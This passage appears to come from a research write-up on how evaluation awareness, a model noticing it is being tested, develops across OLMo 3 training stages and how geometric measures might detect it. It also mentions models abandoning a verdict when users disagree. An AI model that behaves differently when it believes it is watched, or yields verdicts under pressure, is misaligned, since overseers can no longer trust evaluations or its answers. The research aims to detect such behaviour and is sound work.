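The order depended on the route that training took. Five other versions of the 7B model went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, and for these the base model's pattern scored between 0.33 and 0.94. Two models built from the same Llama base also differed on the peanut story. Disagreement raised the chance of abandoning the verdict from 12% to 94% in one and only from 49% to 60% in the other.

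Evaluation awareness may develop in the same way. A model could keep mentioning tests at the same average rate while the requests on which it does so change completely, and which requests those are matters a great deal for safety. The June study's eight answers per request are too few to tell whether this happens. If a model mentions tests in 5% of its answers to a request, there is about a two-thirds chance that none of the eight will mention them. Researchers would need dozens of answers per request at each checkpoint.

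### Dates for a geometric detector to match

These results rule out a single date for evaluation awareness in OLMo 3. They also imply that no single curve could match all the direct measurements:

| Measurement | Course during training | Matching geometric signal |
|---|---|---|
| Direction that separates tests from real use | Present in the base model, turns by the end of supervised fine-tuning, then stays nearly fixed | Change up to the end of fine-tuning, little afterwards |
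| Remarks about tests on safety requests | Rise late in base training and early in fine-tuning, fall at preference optimisation, rise during reinforcement learning | Two periods of increase with a fall between them |
| Largest effect of steering, 7B model | Grows at every stage | Steady increase |

So anyone who claims that a geometric measure detects evaluation awareness has to specify which of these it detects. No published study appears to have computed LLCs or susceptibilities on the OLMo 3 checkpoints. Ji and colleagues reviewed the use of these methods on larger models in November 2026, and their examples were Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and the 9-billion-parameter reward model.

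The reinforcement learning stage is a much better place for a first attempt than the earlier stages, because the training method stays the same while remarks about tests become more common. At the start of supervised fine-tuning, the model learns the chat format, a new style of reasoning and when to refuse in the same 1,000 steps, and any of these could change the geometry. Preference optimisation has only one released checkpoint, so nobody can track changes within it. The direction in the activations hardly changes after fine-tuning, which suggests looking for changes in the components that read it.

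Compute would not be a serious obstacle. If the time per estimate grows in proportion to model size, estimating one whole-model LLC for the 32B model would take about 16 hours on an H200 chip, and the ten checkpoints in the June study would take about 160 hours. The problems with sampling at this scale would remain, so measurements based on changes in the model's predictions would be safer.

Reinforcement learning also makes the model better at mathematics and code, so a general upward trend in the geometry would be weak evidence. The rate of remarks rose unevenly, with ups and downs between checkpoints that were broadly in step across all five benchmarks. A geometric measure that followed these fluctuations, after controlling for the model's accuracy, would be much more convincing than one that only rose. But ten checkpoints provide only nine changes to compare. With a separate measurement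 for each of the 64 layers, about three would pass a 5% significance test by chance, so researchers would have to choose the layer in advance or confirm the result in the 7B model.
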